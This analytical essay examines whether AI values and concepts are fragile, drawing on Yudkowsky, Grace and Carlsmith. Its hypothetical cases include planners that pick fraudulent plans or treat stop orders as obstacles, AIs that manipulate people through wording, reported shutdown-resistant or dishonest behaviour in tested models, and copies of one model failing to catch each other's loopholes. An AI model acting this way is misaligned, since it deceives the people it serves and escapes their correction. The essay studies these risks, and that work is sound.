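Yudkowsky argues that endless repetition is pointless only by a standard that people happen to have, so a superintelligence need not see it that way. Any agent has reason to try new things until it has a good idea which is best, but he thinks most possible agents would then stick with the best one. He considers wanting novelty for its own sake a quirk that evolution gave us. Bushnaq makes much the same point about desires in general.

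The post mostly asserts its conclusion, and Yudkowsky says that the full defense depends on 75% of what he had written for the blog. His examples also assume that the AI has enormous power. If a travel assistant with far less power lacked the concept of boredom, it would book the same hotel every summer, and its owner would complain.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with strange drives would most want a world that is worthless to people, and that a superintelligent one could bring it about. Robin Hanson's review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), paraphrases their argument as the claim that knowing how a mind was trained reveals little about what it will want in other circumstances, just as nobody could easily have predicted that peacocks would like giant tails. But an unpredictable future isn't necessarily worthless, so the argument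 still needs something like the fragility of value. If most of the things an AI might want would leave people with a decent world, we could tolerate not knowing which it would choose.

Yudkowsky has said that the book doesn't lean heavily on his old thesis. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says he expects an AI's values to be roughly right in training, but the outcomes that best satisfy them to be very different from what its makers hoped for. He doesn't expect a near miss, such as an AI that cares about love and fun but not about music. This newer claim is harder to answer because it doesn't require the AI to be missing any particular value.

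### Faces with noses

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies to the older claim that human values are fragile by arguing that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. Yet programs that learn from photographs generate faces that almost always have everything in the right place. Someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. Grace suspects that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009. A system that learns from many examples is more likely to get everything slightly wrong than to leave something out.

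Grace argues that slight errors may be harmless because people's values differ too, probably even after long reflection. If an AI's values fell within the human range, letting it decide the future would be no worse, on average, than letting some other person decide. Laws and incentives can also keep a wider range of values in check, as they do with most cruel people. So the question is how close an AI's values will be to ours and how close they need to be, and Grace says nobody knows the second. She also asks what a disastrous near miss would look like, and whether the AI would, for example, value satisfaction slightly more than joy.

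Her point about slight errors can be made precise. Let U be the score that people would give an outcome and V the score the AI gives it, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If the AI picks its favorite outcome a, and people would have picked b, then

U(a) ≥ V(a) − ε ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε

If an AI's rating of every option is within ε of ours, it may overrate the option it chooses by up to ε and underrate the one we would choose by up to ε, so people lose at most 2ε. On a scale from 0 to 100, an AI whose ratings are never off by more than one point will choose an option within two points of the best, however hard it searches.

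But this works only if the AI is nearly right about every possible outcome, and training can check only some of them. Suppose an AI guards a house and has learned to value what the security cameras show. It rates every ordinary night as the owner would, but it also gives the highest rating to a night when a burglar feeds the cameras a recording of an empty room. One answer to Grace's question is that the AI's values can be almost the same as the owner's on most nights and very different on one.

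### The highest-scoring face

Another weakness of the comparison with faces is that the program Grace describes generates typical faces, whereas a planner searches for whatever scores highest.

Suppose a program learns to score pictures from 0 to 100 for how much they look like a face, and both the program and people score a million pictures. Their scores differ by at most one point on all but ten pictures. Those ten are patterns of static, which the program scores at 100 and people score at 0. The program gives no real face more than 98. The average difference between the scores is at most about 1.001 points, and a test on 1,000 of the pictures chosen at random has a 99% chance of missing all ten patterns.

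Now suppose that half a million of the pictures, including the static, score above 60. Someone who picks one of these at random will get static about once in 50,000 tries, but someone who picks the highest-scoring picture will get it every time. Making the program more accurate about ordinary faces won't help, because searching for the highest score selects the program's worst mistakes. Adversarial examples show that real image networks make mistakes like this.

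Two sets of values can also diverge at the extreme even if neither side misjudges anything. AI Impacts' *argument for ai x risk from variance in human values* gives the example of classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. In a world with 8 units of happiness and 3 of suffering, both would count a painkiller that cuts the suffering to 1 as a gain of 2. But they disagree about whether the original world is better than an empty one, which both score at 0. The classical utilitarian scores the original at 8 − 3 = 5 and wants to keep it, while the negative utilitarian scores it at −3 and prefers the empty one. With unlimited power, the negative utilitarian would empty the universe that the classical utilitarian would fill with happiness.

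Both are human views, so values within the human range are less reassuring than Grace suggests. Carlsmith similarly notes that the usual argument for fragility implies that slight differences in values between two people, or in one person over time, would also be disastrous if somebody optimized hard enough. He thinks we should either doubt the argument or worry about people too, though he grants that AIs differ from us much more than we differ from one another. He hasn't seen anyone work the argument out rigorously. He also mentions exceptions, such as "nice" values that give some weight to what others want.

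Grace doubts that useful AIs need to search so hard. A system can promote an aim fairly reliably without looking for every chance to advance it. If hard optimization tends to produce nasty surprises, customers will prefer systems that do less of it. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

That seems right about many products, including house-cleaning robots. But imitation works only where there are examples to imitate. A system that has to cure a disease nobody has cured can't produce a typical cure the way a face generator produces a typical face. It has to search among unfamiliar options and choose by its own standards. The success of face generators is therefore less reassuring the more people want results beyond what humans have achieved.

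### Honesty and schmonesty

Carlsmith accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that values aimed at long-term outcomes are fragile under extreme optimization, but he denies that anyone has to build an AI with such values. He would rather build what researchers often call corrigible AIs, which follow instructions and never seize power. Yudkowsky uses the word "sovereign" for an AI that people could trust to shape the whole future without accepting correction. Carlsmith points out that, on the usual argument, even a sovereign with perfect values would take over the world, because it could do more good that way. He argues that an AI with imperfect values might still leave people in control.

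He asks us to imagine an AI that is safe partly because it cares about honesty and won't lie even to gain power. A second AI cares instead about "schmonesty", which led to the same behavior in training and testing but differs from honesty in some other cases. The second AI isn't necessarily dangerous. Suppose two people, Bob and Sally, disagree about whether some far-fetched act would be honest. If you trust Sally in an unusual situation, Bob's slightly different concept of honesty gives you some reason to doubt him, but not much reason to expect him to lie.

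Carlsmith thinks small differences do less harm here because honesty usually works as a filter. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses what to say on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest thing she could say. She refuses to lie now even if refusing will lead her to tell five lies later, so she isn't trying to minimize the number of lies in the world, or even the number she tells.

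Carlsmith compares this with the difference between recognizing unusual pictures of cats and creating the most cat-like picture possible. A slightly wrong concept of a cat is usually good enough for recognizing cats, but it may fail badly when a search looks for the most extreme example. How badly it fails depends on the kind of search. Current AIs produce reasonable cats when asked for the most cat-like image. He thinks a fairer test would search for the image that most strongly activates a network's category of cat, because an AI may not know which image that is, just as people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them. Nobody knows how human the result would look if someone could run the same search on a person.

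Even if an AI tried to be as schmonest as possible, its actions might be strange without being dangerous. The most honest action and the most schmonest action could be quite different, but neither has to involve taking over the world. By contrast, an AI that wants to maximize some long-term outcome has a reason to seek power, whatever that outcome is.

How reassuring this is depends on whether the filter is too strict or too permissive. If schmonesty counts sarcasm as lying, the AI would be tiresome to talk to but no more dangerous than an honest one. But if schmonesty counts only false sentences as lies, the AI could mislead people with carefully chosen truths. An AI with either version could behave perfectly in a test that contained neither sarcasm nor misleading truths. Developers can tolerate a good deal of excess strictness, but they have to look for excess permissiveness and train against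 it.

### When a planner wants something else

Carlsmith concedes that people will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, such as making money over ten years. Such an AI may find a way around any rule that limits it. If it won't lie, it may find a harmful plan that doesn't quite count as lying. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbor problem.

The example of the million pictures also applies to plans. Suppose a program scores a million plans for honesty and half a million pass, including ten frauds that it wrongly scores as honest. An AI that chose among the passing plans for reasons unrelated to honesty would pick a fraud about once in 50,000 tries. But fraud can be very profitable, and if the ten frauds would earn more than any honest plan, an AI that picks the most profitable passing plan will choose a fraud every time. Maximizing profit leads it to the mistakes in its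 concept of honesty, even though it never tries to maximize honesty. Much weaker systems already do something similar, as o4-mini did with the innocently named tool in Sehwag and Siegel's tests.

Carlsmith's first answer is to limit what an AI can do, since the problem is worst when the AI has very many ways to gain power. Giving the rule more weight can also help if the AI is tempted to break it knowingly. But an AI with an absolute ban on lying might become obsessed with the tiniest chance of saying something false. Extra weight also doesn't help with the ten frauds, because the AI already classifies them as honest.

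One of Carlsmith's answers depends on why the AI pursues money. If it does so only because its instructions tell it to, it has no separate desire for money to conflict with the rest of the instructions. If it then misunderstands its instructions in a strange situation, it may also get worse at making money, which would be inconvenient but safe. Carlsmith admits that a slightly wrong rule is more dangerous when it has to restrain a separate desire.

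A commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubts that current methods will produce an AI without such a drive. The commenter suggests that people follow norms largely because they care how they see themselves, whereas developers will mostly train AIs to achieve results. The AI's norms would then be superficial, and the planner beneath them would treat an order to stop as an obstacle. OpenAI's o3 somewhat supports this, since its drive to finish tasks evidently didn't depend on following instructions.

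A closer match between the AI's concepts and ours wouldn't solve the whole problem. Carlsmith points out that if the argument about unblocked neighbors is sound, even an AI whose rules match human moral ideals perfectly would take over, using honest and otherwise virtuous means. Better concepts can remove the ten frauds from the list of approved plans, but they can't guarantee that the best remaining plan leaves people in charge. The AI also needs some aversion to taking control, or few opportunities to do it.

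Carlsmith also objects that nobody has shown corrigibility to be fragile in the way Yudkowsky claims value is. To show this, someone would have to argue that a slightly different set of rules, which produced the same behavior in testing, would probably lead a powerful AI to seize power. The example of the frauds shows how this could happen, but not that it is likely. It assumes that the rules have a gap, that the AI can find and use it, and that doing so serves the AI's goals better than anything the rules correctly allow.

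### Manipulation

Borderline cases often matter less than clear ones. In Carlsmith's example, someone who values life wonders whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive. The features that make the pattern a doubtful case of life also make it less important. If all borderline cases were like that, it would hardly matter if an AI extended our concepts to them differently than we would. But Carlsmith offers manipulation as a case where the difference matters enormously.

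He thinks people care so much about not being manipulated that it would be a catastrophe if AIs systematically manipulated humanity. But we have only a rough idea of what manipulation is. Brainwashing certainly counts, while an emotional speech may or may not. Familiar examples give little guidance, because an advanced AI could predict and control people's reactions far better than parents can with their children or advertisers with their customers.

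Suppose a patient asks such an AI whether to have an operation. It can truthfully tell her that 90% of patients survive or that 10% die, and it knows she will agree if she hears the first and refuse if she hears the second. A human doctor who didn't know this could use whichever wording seemed natural, but when the AI chooses the wording, it is in effect making her decision. An AI that is unsure whether a statement is honest can often say nothing, but silence may be no better here, since the AI also knows what she will do if it doesn't answer.

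The AI can't always ask people what to do, either. Carlsmith notes that the situation may be too complicated for them to understand, or there may be no time. The AI may also know that the patient would approve of its choice if it explained it one way and object if it explained it another way. Asking her would then raise the same problem.

His comparison with cats is least convincing here. Most unusual pictures of cats still clearly show cats, so a classifier with a slightly alien concept can get them right. A very persuasive AI, by contrast, would constantly face choices on which people have no settled view. Carlsmith recognizes this and says that such cases demand a closer match, both in the concept an AI starts with and in how it extends that concept. He calls a slightly inhuman way of extending concepts "schmilosophy". It may be good enough to stop an AI from telling obvious lies, but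 it might not stop the AI from manipulating people.

He would like to postpone the hardest philosophical questions until safe AIs can help with them, perhaps by helping researchers build AIs with more human-like motives. That could work for policy on colonizing space. It is harder for questions about manipulation, because the AIs helping researchers will probably be able to manipulate them. Researchers could start with work that doesn't require trusting an AI's claims, such as proofs that a computer can check. But they would still need the AI's advice on questions whose answers a computer can't check.

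### How much agreement each use needs

No experiment has measured how much carry-over is enough, but these arguments suggest that different uses would require very different amounts.

| Use | Where the AI must extend concepts or values as people would | How close the match must be |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting ordinary cases or imitating people | Typical cases | Rough, if people can catch and correct mistakes |
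| Refusing plainly dangerous acts, such as killing people or resisting shutdown | Clear cases, even in unfamiliar situations | The concepts can be somewhat alien, but the refusals must be extremely reliable |
| Pursuing long-term results within rules | The edges of the rules, especially where a gap would be profitable | Close, with limits on what the AI can do |
| Advising people whose reactions it can predict | New cases on which people have no settled view | Very close, including in how the AI extends its concepts |
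| Shaping the whole future without correction | The outcomes it would most like to bring about, however strange | Almost exact, if value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks |

All of these uses except sorting require the AI to act on the human concept as well as understand it. A close match also doesn't guarantee reliability. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% dishonesty rate in Gray Swan's tests would mean 80 dishonest results in 10,000 similar tasks. A company that checks its AI's work could tolerate that, but the same rate would be dangerous in an AI that had 10,000 chances to escape human control.

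Carlsmith hopes that if future AIs follow instructions about as reliably as today's chatbots, the great majority that behave well can help people deal with the few that don't. This might work if the failures are unrelated. But copies of the same model have the same concepts, so if one copy finds a loophole in its rules, the copies meant to stop it may not see anything wrong.
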